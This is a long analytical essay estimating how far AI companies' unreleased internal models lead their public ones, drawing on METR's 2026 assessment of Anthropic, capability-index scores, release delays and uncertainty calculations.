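An estimate of the capability gap should compare the internal and public models at equal budgets, then add the effect of higher spending separately, to avoid counting the same advantage twice. A published internal result, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, may reflect both a more capable model and higher spending.

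The budget can still affect the comparison. If METR's hypothesis is right and models differ in how well they use extra tokens, the gap may be small when both models answer briefly and large when both work for days. Tests at a subscriber's budget would then underestimate how far ahead an internal model is on the long research projects the companies use it for.

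## A check against measured scores: Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026

Outsiders rarely have internal scores to compare with their estimates. But on 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, with a dated chart of capability scores for both public and unreleased Claude models. Outsiders can use the chart to measure the gap between the two groups over seven months of 2026 and compare it with an estimate made by multiplying the rate of progress by the release delay. The measured and estimated gaps roughly agree, but outsiders know too little about the delays for this to be a strict test.

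### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for a little over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR also drew on employee surveys, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The scores on the chart are therefore Anthropic's own measurements, which METR analysed.

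METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. It isn't obvious which result would have suited the company best, since fast progress attracts investors but also worries regulators.

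Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, which is why most of the key evidence is missing. METR could still disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions concern the causes of the speed-up. For example, one Anthropic researcher's favourite explanation appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not have reached a firm conclusion.

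### Anthropic's version of the capabilities index

The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's adaptation of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic first published it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The AECI uses Epoch's statistical method but different data. According to an online profile of Epoch AI, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic.

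Anthropic can use internal benchmarks to collect many scores for a model that no outsider can test. When METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 in September, for instance, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). But few results connect Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the two scales can place the same model at different levels.

The AECI and Epoch's index differ enough to ruin an estimate that mixes their scores. Second-hand accounts of METR's figures put Mythos 5.1 at 172.5 on the AECI, while Fable 5.1 scored about 164 on Epoch's index. Subtracting one score from the other would give a gap of more than 8 points, even though Fable 5.1 is presumably the same model with more safeguards.

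Comparing scores across editions of the AECI also requires care. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 with 11 evaluations, rather than the 25 used for earlier launches, and that all the values on the new chart moved slightly. Anthropic published these results as a plot, so outsiders had to read the numbers off it.

### About twice the earlier pace

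METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in the past year as it would previously have made in two.

Anthropic had found much the same ratio in the spring, from fewer models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, gives the company's figures as 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and 28.8 points a year from then on, a ratio of 1.86. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads a recent trend of 29 points a year, or about 2.4 points a month, from METR's chart.

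The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Under other reasonable methods of analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

One such choice is whether to fit a bend or a jump. dprkay suspects that Mythos Preview was a single large improvement, followed by a smaller rise in the pace. With a jump included, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one, and the line fits the data quite well. Anthropic's figures for the spring give this idea some support. A general speed-up should have lifted both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which reached the public later, but Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's old trend line and Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 above it.

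The Opus models then caught up quickly. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's line for recent releases rises 34.8 points a year, possibly because Anthropic can train smaller models to imitate a larger one. A jump in one family of models can therefore look like a change in the slope of the overall trend once the others follow.

#### The lower figure for all developers

When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.4 the better estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are inflated and 1.9 is more trustworthy.

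In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's appear to have sped up in a similar way only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score from any company began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. If some companies had already sped up before METR's comparison began, adding their models would steepen the earlier line and shrink the ratio.

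This dispute matters a lot for forecasting 2027, but less for measuring the gap in 2026. The gap depends on how fast Anthropic's models improve now, while the ratio compares that pace with an earlier one. If the earlier pace was 21 points a year instead of 15, the ratio falls to 1.4, but the current pace is still 29.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, in partial agreement with nostalgebraist. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

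In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This figure follows if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

METR's overall conclusion draws on the interviews and the redacted evidence as well as the AECI. METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved held this view. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, as does most of the benchmark evidence. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),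 published the same day, covers Anthropic's August risk report.

### The measured gap

METR's chart dates each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which is close to the start of the release delay. The chart also has separate entries for early versions of some models, including the version of Mythos Preview that staff received in February. It therefore doesn't count abilities that the model gained later as available to staff at the earlier date.

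The unreleased models on the chart have labels instead of names. The table compares the most recent of them, "Model 4", with some earlier and later Claude models. The first three scores come from second-hand accounts of METR's figures. The last two come from *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), which takes the internal score from Jared Kaplan's post publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

| Model | Who could use it | Date in 2026 | AECI score |
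|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | trusted partners | about 1 September | 172.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | the public | about 22 September | 174.5 |
| Model 4 | Anthropic staff | late September | 178.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | the public | early November | 179.4 |
| Unnamed internal model | inside Anthropic | by 4 December | 186.3 |

The dates for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are the dates of METR's evaluations. The Opus 5.5 evaluation (METR, 2026) also appeared in that model's system card.

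In late September, Anthropic's best internal model on the chart was 4.1 points ahead of its best public one. By 4 December the gap was 6.9 points. Lifland compares this to the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The December figure is less certain because it is unclear from Kaplan's post whether most employees could use the internal model. If only a few researchers had it, METR would not yet have put it on the chart.

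#### Seven months, day by day

As the stepwise example showed, the gap on a single date can be unrepresentative, so an average over many days is more useful. Brinton calculated one from METR's chart in *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post from November. The calculation compared internal capability with what the public could use on each day from late February, when staff received the early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they received Model 4. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points.

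That figure is calculated as if Claude Fable 5 had remained available after its launch. Accounting for its withdrawal in June raises the average to 5.4 points. A further variation gives 4.5 points.

An outage of 19 days is less than a tenth of the period, so it must have widened the gap a lot while it lasted. Spread over about 31 weeks, an extra 0.4 points a day adds up to roughly 87 point-days. Divided by 19 days, that is about 4.5 points. In other words, the best Claude model still on sale was probably 4 or 5 points weaker than Fable 5, and the gap may have nearly doubled overnight without any progress inside Anthropic. (The "about 5" is a rounded number, so the true drop could be a couple of points larger or smaller.)

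Anthropic's spring figures are a partial check on Brinton's. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it, a difference of 4.8. The line rose by up to a point between the two launches, so Mythos Preview was about 4 or 5 points better than the newest publicly available model. This agrees with Brinton's average, but both calculations use Anthropic's scores, so any error in those scores would affect both.

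A five-point gap is two months of progress at Anthropic's current pace, or four months at its pace before October 2025, so the gap in months depends on the pace chosen.

### Does the formula predict five points?

On average, the gap should equal the rate of progress multiplied by the release delay. The rate on METR's chart is about 29 points a year. The delay is harder to estimate, because Mythos Preview is the only Anthropic model with a known date of wide internal use. The table shows the gap the formula gives for Mythos Preview's delay and for the other delays discussed earlier.

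| Assumed delay | Where it comes from | Predicted average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | low estimate for GPT-6 Astra | 1.7 points |
| 6 weeks | high estimate for GPT-6 Astra | 3.3 points |
| 2 months | middle of the one-to-three-month rule of thumb | 4.8 points |
| 15 weeks | from Mythos Preview's internal use to Fable 5's release | 8.3 points |
| 6 months | the higher rule of thumb | 14.5 points |

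The rule of thumb for newly pretrained models predicts a gap of 4.8 points at its midpoint, close to Brinton's 5. But the rule's full range of one to three months gives 2.4 to 7.3 points, so the close match is partly luck. Mythos Preview's delay predicts too large a gap, as expected, because Anthropic held that model back for unusually long. Astra's delay predicts too small a gap, and Astra is another company's model.

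The result counts against the six-month rule, at least as a claim about release delays. A six-month delay would produce a gap of 5 points only if Anthropic were improving by 10 points a year, which is slower than both its old pace and its new one.

It is more informative to work backwards from the gap to the delay. If the average gap was 5 points and the rate of improvement was 29 points a year, a typical improvement took about nine weeks to get from Anthropic's staff to the public. Applying METR's confidence interval for the speed-up to the old pace gives a rate between about 23 and 43 points a year, which implies a delay between 6 and 11 weeks. This estimate covers all the models on the chart, including those for which Anthropic has never published a date. It also gives more weight to the improvements that matter more, as the average in the stepwise example did.

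The average *lag* was longer than nine weeks by about half the usual time between new internal models. If staff got a better model every six weeks, for instance, the average lag was about 12 weeks. Multiplying 12 weeks by the rate would predict 6.7 points, which is too high by half a step, as in the stepwise example.

#### A test on Model 4

The check for Model 4 is slightly different because it runs forward in time. In late September, Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5. At 29 points a year, public models should have needed a little over seven weeks to catch up. Fable 5.2, which scored 0.8 points higher than Model 4, came out about six weeks later.

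One successful prediction does not prove much. Anthropic may well have built Fable 5.2 from Model 4, in which case the timing reflects its launch schedule more than any general law of progress. The two scores may also come from different editions of the AECI. Still, the delay predicted from the gap in points was within two weeks of the actual delay, and an error of several months would have been easy to notice.

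#### What an outsider would have predicted

Outsiders normally have to estimate the gap from the public rate of progress, which would have given a smaller number here. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, a nine-week delay amounts to only 2.4 points on the ECI, half the gap measured on the AECI.

The shortfall could come entirely from the difference between the two scales. If AECI points were half the size of ECI points, both figures would describe the same gap. But nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's speed-up also appears in ordinary ECI scores, and that the company is now improving faster than OpenAI, so some of the shortfall is probably real. Epoch's line mostly covers a period when Anthropic was improving at its older, slower pace. An outsider who applied that line to Anthropic in the summer of 2026 would have underestimated the gap, perhaps by as much as half.

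Measuring the gap and the rate of progress on the same scale removes this problem. The implied delay is the gap divided by the rate, so any error in the size of a point cancels out.

### From one company to the whole frontier

Brinton compared Anthropic's internal models only with Anthropic's public ones, so the result can be larger or smaller than the capability gap across all companies.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 left people who used only Claude with a best available model that was 4 or 5 AECI points worse. But GPT-5.5 Pro stayed on sale, and Epoch's index puts it within 1.5 points of Fable 5. On that scale, the public frontier hardly moved, and most of the rise from 5 to 5.4 would disappear from an average that covered all companies. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 2 ECI points more than Fable 5.1. The best public model was therefore closer to Anthropic's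 internal models than Anthropic's own products were.

However, if the unreleased model that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem was better than Model 4, the true internal frontier in September was higher than anything on METR's chart. Anthropic can't use the AECI to check this, because it can't run its internal benchmarks on a competitor's unreleased model.

The chart may also miss some of what Anthropic's own staff had, because it shows only a few snapshots, taken at different stages of training. dprkay noticed that two of the internal entries, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. If so, small differences on the chart may reflect how far post-training had progressed on a particular day. Staff may also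 have used better versions between snapshots, in which case an average that holds each score constant until the next entry would be slightly too low.

Noise in the scores affects the average less than it affects any single comparison. Individual AECI scores have large error bars, and dprkay says the apparent change of pace could just be noise. Errors in different models' scores tend to cancel over seven months, but only a handful of models determine the average, and one of them, Mythos Preview, accounts for nearly half of the period. If Anthropic had released it in March, the average would have been much lower.

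## When the rate of progress is itself rising

Every estimate so far has multiplied the lag by a single rate of progress, which works if models improve at a steady pace. If progress is speeding up, the result is too small, because outsiders measure the rate from released models, which reflect the pace inside the companies some months ago.

### The formula for a changing rate

Suppose the lag is four months, and the best internal models gained 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 points over the last four months. The gap is the sum of these gains, 4.6 points. If the lag stays at four months, public models will make the same gains in the same order over the next four months. They are therefore gaining only about 1 point a month now, and an outsider who multiplies that rate by the lag gets 4 points instead of 4.6.

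In other words, when the lag is constant, today's public rate is the internal rate of one lag ago. If the rate grows by a constant percentage, the sum has a simple form:

capability gap = public rate × lag × (2^x − 1) ÷ (0.693 × x)

Here *x* is the lag divided by the time the rate takes to double, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If the rate doubles every year and the lag is four months, *x* is one-third, and the internal rate is 26% higher than the public rate (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The gap is only 12.5% larger than rate × lag, because the internal rate was lower earlier in the four months, so rate × lag underestimates the true gap by about 11%.

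The table repeats the calculation for a longer lag and for faster acceleration, with a public rate of 14 ECI points a year.

| Lag | Rate doubles every | Internal rate ÷ public rate | Rate × lag | True gap | Share of the gap missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 1.26 | 4.7 points | 5.2 points | 11% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1.59 | 4.7 points | 5.9 points | 21% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2.52 | 4.7 points | 7.7 points | 39% |
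| 12 months | 12 months | 2 | 14 points | 20.2 points | 31% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 4 | 14 points | 30.3 points | 54% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 16 | 14 points | 75.7 points | 82% |

With a lag of four months and a rate that doubles every year, the correction is about half a point, much less than the 3 or 4 points by which an individual model can differ from the trend. With a lag of a year, the correction is 6 points even at the slowest acceleration in the table. On the time-horizon and compute scales, the correction applies to the exponent. If a four-month lag would be a factor of 2 at the public rate, the corrected factor is 2^1.125, or about 2.2.

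Outsiders can make a bigger mistake by using an old trend line. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year is an average over the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026. If the rate had doubled every year, it would have reached about 24 points a year by the end, and a four-month lag would amount to 9 points instead of 4.7. Most of the difference comes from averaging over the 21 months, and only a little from the rate continuing to rise during the lag.

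### Has the public rate been rising?

The rate of progress in public models last clearly changed in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 set a new record on the ECI. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend to those 17 records, and of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The bend could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

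A single bend in the trend misleads outsiders only for a while. If the lag was four months at the time, the pace inside the companies must have changed in about December 2023. By April 2024 the internal frontier would have gained 5.2 points, while an outsider using the old public rate would have estimated a gap of 2.8 points. From then on, public models improved at the new rate as well, so multiplying the rate by the lag gave an accurate estimate of the gap again for anyone who had noticed the change. Noticing can take much longer than the lag, though, and the scores Epoch used run to 20 months after the bend.

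If the rate keeps rising, the error never goes away. With so few record-setting models, a single bend in the trend is hard to tell from a continuous rise in the rate. Epoch AI compared its bent line with a straight line but not with a smooth exponential curve, and it has acknowledged that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single bend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted scores from the following six months. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several continuously accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

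A rough check of Epoch AI's scores shows little sign that progress sped up continuously up to the summer of 2026. In the September data, the highest score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If the rate had doubled every year, it would have been about 1.8 times as high in the second period as in the first. The result depends on the starting point, because OpenAI's o1 came out only three months after o1-mini and scored 6 points higher. Starting from o1, the rate rose from 11.5 to 14.9 points a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about two years.

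The record then went from 162.5 in June to 173 in November, a pace of 25 points a year. If Epoch's refit raised the top scores by about 2 points, as it did GPT-5.2's, the pace was about 20 points a year. Five months of data can't show whether this is a new bend, the start of a continuous rise in the pace, or a lucky run of releases.

The 2024 acceleration probably had little to do with AI helping to build AI. Epoch links it to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models at the time could do very little research. METR's time horizon for GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models in April 2024, was under seven minutes. So the rate of progress can nearly double without AI doing the research, and another such acceleration could happen without starting a feedback loop.

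### Why the same lag might hide more and more capability

Many people who expect the gap to grow are thinking of such a loop. Their argument has three premises:

1. Internal models speed up the company's research.
2. The resulting improvements reach the internal frontier before they reach the public.
3. Companies do not shorten their lag enough to compensate.

If all three are true, each year the same number of months covers more progress than it did the year before.

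#### Internal models speed up research

OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence from inside a company. In September 2026, it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than the hours people worked. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

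These are measures of activity, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast. Its computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. People still set most of the direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

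When researchers become more productive, progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. In the spring of 2026, Todd calculated the effect at Anthropic. Staff there estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the figure at around 1.6. Todd also distrusted the staff's estimate, because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. A 1.6-fold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2. Anthropic itself estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the rate of progress.

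Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's estimates in November, which is much higher than Todd's figure. The result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. If productivity affects progress as Todd's figures imply, a 1.7-fold speed-up would require researchers to be about four times as productive, which is what Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring.

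The group then moved its forecasts earlier. All the authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before the update, the author with the shortest timeline had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. Much of the change comes from the higher current rate of progress alone, since a simple extrapolation reaches that level by the end of 2027 even with no further acceleration.

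How fast the speed-up itself is growing matters for the gap. One of the group's calculations combines a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 with 1.7 in November. That is growth of 42% in six months, which doubles the pace in almost exactly a year, as in the first row of the table above. If these numbers are right, an outsider who knows the current public rate underestimates a four-month gap by only about 11%. Future growth is harder to judge. By May 2027 the speed-up would be about 2.4 if it keeps growing by the same percentage, or about 3.5 if the part above 1 keeps growing by the same factor as it did from 0.2 to 0.7.

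Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

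Less than two months later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

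Both statements can be true. AI might have become much more useful at DeepMind between October and late November. Or it might be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before, if it now does work that people used to do. The October finding deserves more weight because Google made it in a safety assessment and supported it with measurements, whereas the interview included no figure for the speed-up. But the finding covers only Google. The internal frontier can accelerate while Google's models improve at a steady rate, if Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead and speeding up.

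Benchmarks may also make models look more useful for research than they are. Epoch found acceleration mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and companies can train models heavily. It found none on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts at each machine-learning task and no outside tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Companies might therefore report rapidly rising scores while their researchers still spend most of their time deciding what to try, a job that agents hardly do yet. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a broader version of this disagreement, based on a workshop held by a Washington research centre. Some observers see current AI use as a step towards fully automated research, and others as an ordinary extension of existing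 software tools.

Taken together, the evidence makes some speed-up at Anthropic and OpenAI likely, but its size is uncertain and its growth rate even more so.

#### The speed-up reaches the internal frontier first

This premise is almost true by definition. A faster research team produces a better internal model, and the public sees the improvement after the lag. Staff also use the better model first, as OpenAI's Codex team did when it used Astra to bring its plans forward.

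Liberty asks whether such a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". If each unreleased model helps a company build the next one before rivals catch up with the last, the company may keep a lead after each release. Besides helping with research, better models can make each chip more productive. On selected parts of two open models, code that Codex and Astra wrote for OpenAI's new Jalapeño chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

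But other developers also benefit from any speed-up once a company releases the model. Liberty notes that Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, and other developers can buy the same help. The owner's advantage comes from the difference between its internal model and the best one on sale. Suppose the speed-up depended only on the model and had grown from 1.2 to 1.7 as above. A rival that relied on a public model four months behind would work at about 1.35 times the normal pace while the owner worked at 1.7 times. That would be a considerable advantage if it lasted a year, but a much smaller one if it shrank at every release.

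#### Companies do not shorten the lag enough

To keep the capability gap from growing, a company has to halve its lag whenever its rate of progress doubles. If the rate doubles every year, a four-month lag must fall to two months after one year and to one month after two years. Some delays, such as outside testing and legal review, depend on people, so they may be hard to shorten at that pace.

Companies can release models much faster than they used to. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. Faisal describes them as different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they were not successive generations. But frequent launches give the public each improvement sooner.

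### A longer lag

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the lag to get longer. Patel argues that as progress speeds up, the same delay will mean a larger gap in capability, and that companies will have growing reasons to delay.

To release a model, a company has to build filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and deal with legal questions. It also has to train the model for jobs its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model, and the faster the company's research is going, the more progress it gives up. Patel also expects a backlash once models can do entire office jobs, because every release could threaten another group of workers. Companies may worry about how governments and the public would react. Meanwhile the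 benefit of releasing shrinks, because a company may expect to earn far more from reaching superintelligence first than from a few extra months of sales.

If Patel is right, the usual calculation becomes less reliable because a lengthening lag slows public progress, and outsiders could easily miss the error. Suppose internal models gain a steady 20 points a year while the lag grows from four months to eight over one year. Public models then gain only eight months' worth of progress that year, or 13.3 points. An outsider who multiplies 13.3 points a year by the eight-month lag gets a gap of 8.9 points, but the true gap is 13.3. If companies stopped releasing better models altogether, the public rate would fall to zero, and the calculation would show no gap while the real one grew every month.

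A shrinking lag makes public models appear to improve faster than internal ones. If the lag falls from four months to two over half a year, the public sees eight months of progress in six, a rate one third faster than the internal one. Quicker releases like Google's may explain some of the jump in the ECI record in the autumn of 2026. Outsiders should therefore check whether the lag has changed before they treat a faster public trend as evidence of faster research.

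Competition is the main reason to doubt Patel's prediction. The incentive to hold models back is strongest for a company with a clear lead. When several companies have similar models, one that withholds its best loses customers to the others, and revenue it could have spent on chips. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. A company would need very patient investors to give up much of that growth.

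For most models, competition seems to be the stronger force so far, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new flagship models in the autumn of 2026. Patel's argument better fits models with dangerous abilities. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for months because of its skill at hacking, and as models improve, more of them will probably raise such concerns.

The same safety concerns can also slow progress inside the companies, which narrows the gap if releases continue. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Ars Technica that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. During such a delay, public models can catch up with internal ones even if the company doesn't speed up its releases.

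## Combining the uncertainties: an estimate for December 2026

Outsiders don't know the exact lag or rate of progress, so they can only estimate the capability gap as a range. They can set a range for each, then work out which values of lag times rate are plausible. For early December 2026, they also have some direct evidence that narrows the estimate.

### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

Suppose the best guess for the lag is three months, with a 90% chance that it is between one and nine months. The low end would fit a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI held back for about three to six weeks, and the high end allows for a company keeping a model internal for most of a year.

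Suppose also that the best guess for the rate is 1.8 ECI points a month, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 3. The low end is about 13 points a year, close to Epoch AI's trend of 14. The high end is 36 points a year, somewhat faster than Anthropic's recent pace on its own index.

The median gap is 3 × 1.8, or 5.4 points. Multiplying the two low figures gives 1.1 points, and multiplying the two high ones gives 27. That range is too wide because, if the lag and the rate are independent, there is only one chance in 400 that both are in their lowest 5%.

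A better method treats both numbers as lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits quantities that can't be negative and that we might easily get wrong by a factor of two or three. The product of two lognormal numbers is also lognormal, so the calculation is short:

1. Express each range as a factor. The ends of the lag's range are 3 times higher and lower than its median, and the ends of the rate's range are about 1.65 times higher and lower.
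2. Take natural logarithms, which gives 1.10 for the lag and 0.50 for the rate.
3. Combine them like the sides of a right-angled triangle: √(1.10² + 0.50²) = 1.21.
4. Convert back to a factor: e^1.21 = 3.35.

The 90% range for the gap therefore runs from 5.4 ÷ 3.35 to 5.4 × 3.35, or about 1.6 to 18 points. The mean is 7.1 points, higher than the median of 5.4, because the gap could be much larger than the median but can't fall below zero.

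Uncertainty about the lag accounts for 83% of the variance on the log scale (1.10² out of 1.21²). If outsiders knew the lag was exactly three months, the range would shrink to 3.3–8.9 points. If they instead knew the rate was exactly 1.8 points a month, the range would still be 1.8–16 points. One reliable date of internal access would therefore narrow the range more than a more precise trend line would.

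### When long lags and fast progress go together

A long lag may be more likely when progress is fast, though the calculation assumed it is not. Companies tend to hold back their largest advances longest, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, and a company gives up more progress by launching a model when its research is going fast.

A correlation adds a term to the sum in step 3, equal to twice the correlation times the product of the two logarithms. With a correlation of 0.5, the sum becomes 1.10² + 0.50² + (2 × 0.5 × 1.10 × 0.50), and its square root rises from 1.21 to 1.42.

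| Correlation between lag and rate | Median gap | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.4 points | 2.1 to 14 points |
| 0 | 5.4 points | 1.6 to 18 points |
| 0.5 | 5.4 points | 1.3 to 22 points |

The correlation could also be negative. If rapid progress makes companies race to release their models, as Google seemed to do in the autumn, the lag is short when the rate is high, and the range narrows. The evidence is too thin to choose a value, but a correlation of 0.5 in either direction changes the top of the range by about 4 points, much less than the uncertainty about the lag does.

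### What the two ranges leave out

Individual models can score above or below the trend. METR tested this with Anthropic's scores, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article. METR fitted trend lines to Mythos 5 and earlier models, then used them to predict the scores of four later models. A line with a lasting speed-up missed by 1.9 points, and a line with a single jump missed by 3.9.

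The gap is the difference between two models' scores, and both scores can be off the trend. If each is typically off by 1.9 points, independently of the other, the gap is typically off by about 2.7. Adding an error of that size to the worked example raises the top of the range only from 18 to about 19 points, but lowers the bottom from 1.6 to roughly zero. When the expected gap is small, a public model that scores above the trend can easily match an internal model that scores on it.

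The scores also contain measurement error. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the ECI. By 23 October, their scores had risen to 169 and 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter). New benchmark results or a change of method could have caused the rise. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

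Anthropic's scores also depend on which tests are used. 新智元 reports that METR found problems with three of the 15 benchmarks used to score Anthropic's unreleased Model 4. Some had faulty questions or a few extremely hard ones. Leaving those three out raised the model's score by 1.1 points, or about two weeks of progress at Anthropic's pace.

A third possible error is that the best internal model is one outsiders have never heard of, which would make the true gap larger than the one they calculate from known models. This matters less for the worked example, whose nine-month upper limit leaves room for a secret model, than for a comparison of published scores.

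### The public frontier in early December

The best models on sale in early December were all about a month old or less. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in early November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra probably came out after 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart still listed the original Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as joint leaders. It was out by 26 November, when *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared all three new models.

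GDPx is a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. They considered Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Neon a big improvement for Google but still overrated. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also the top two models on the ECI, where the record is 173. The public frontier for most purposes is therefore one of these two, depending on the task.

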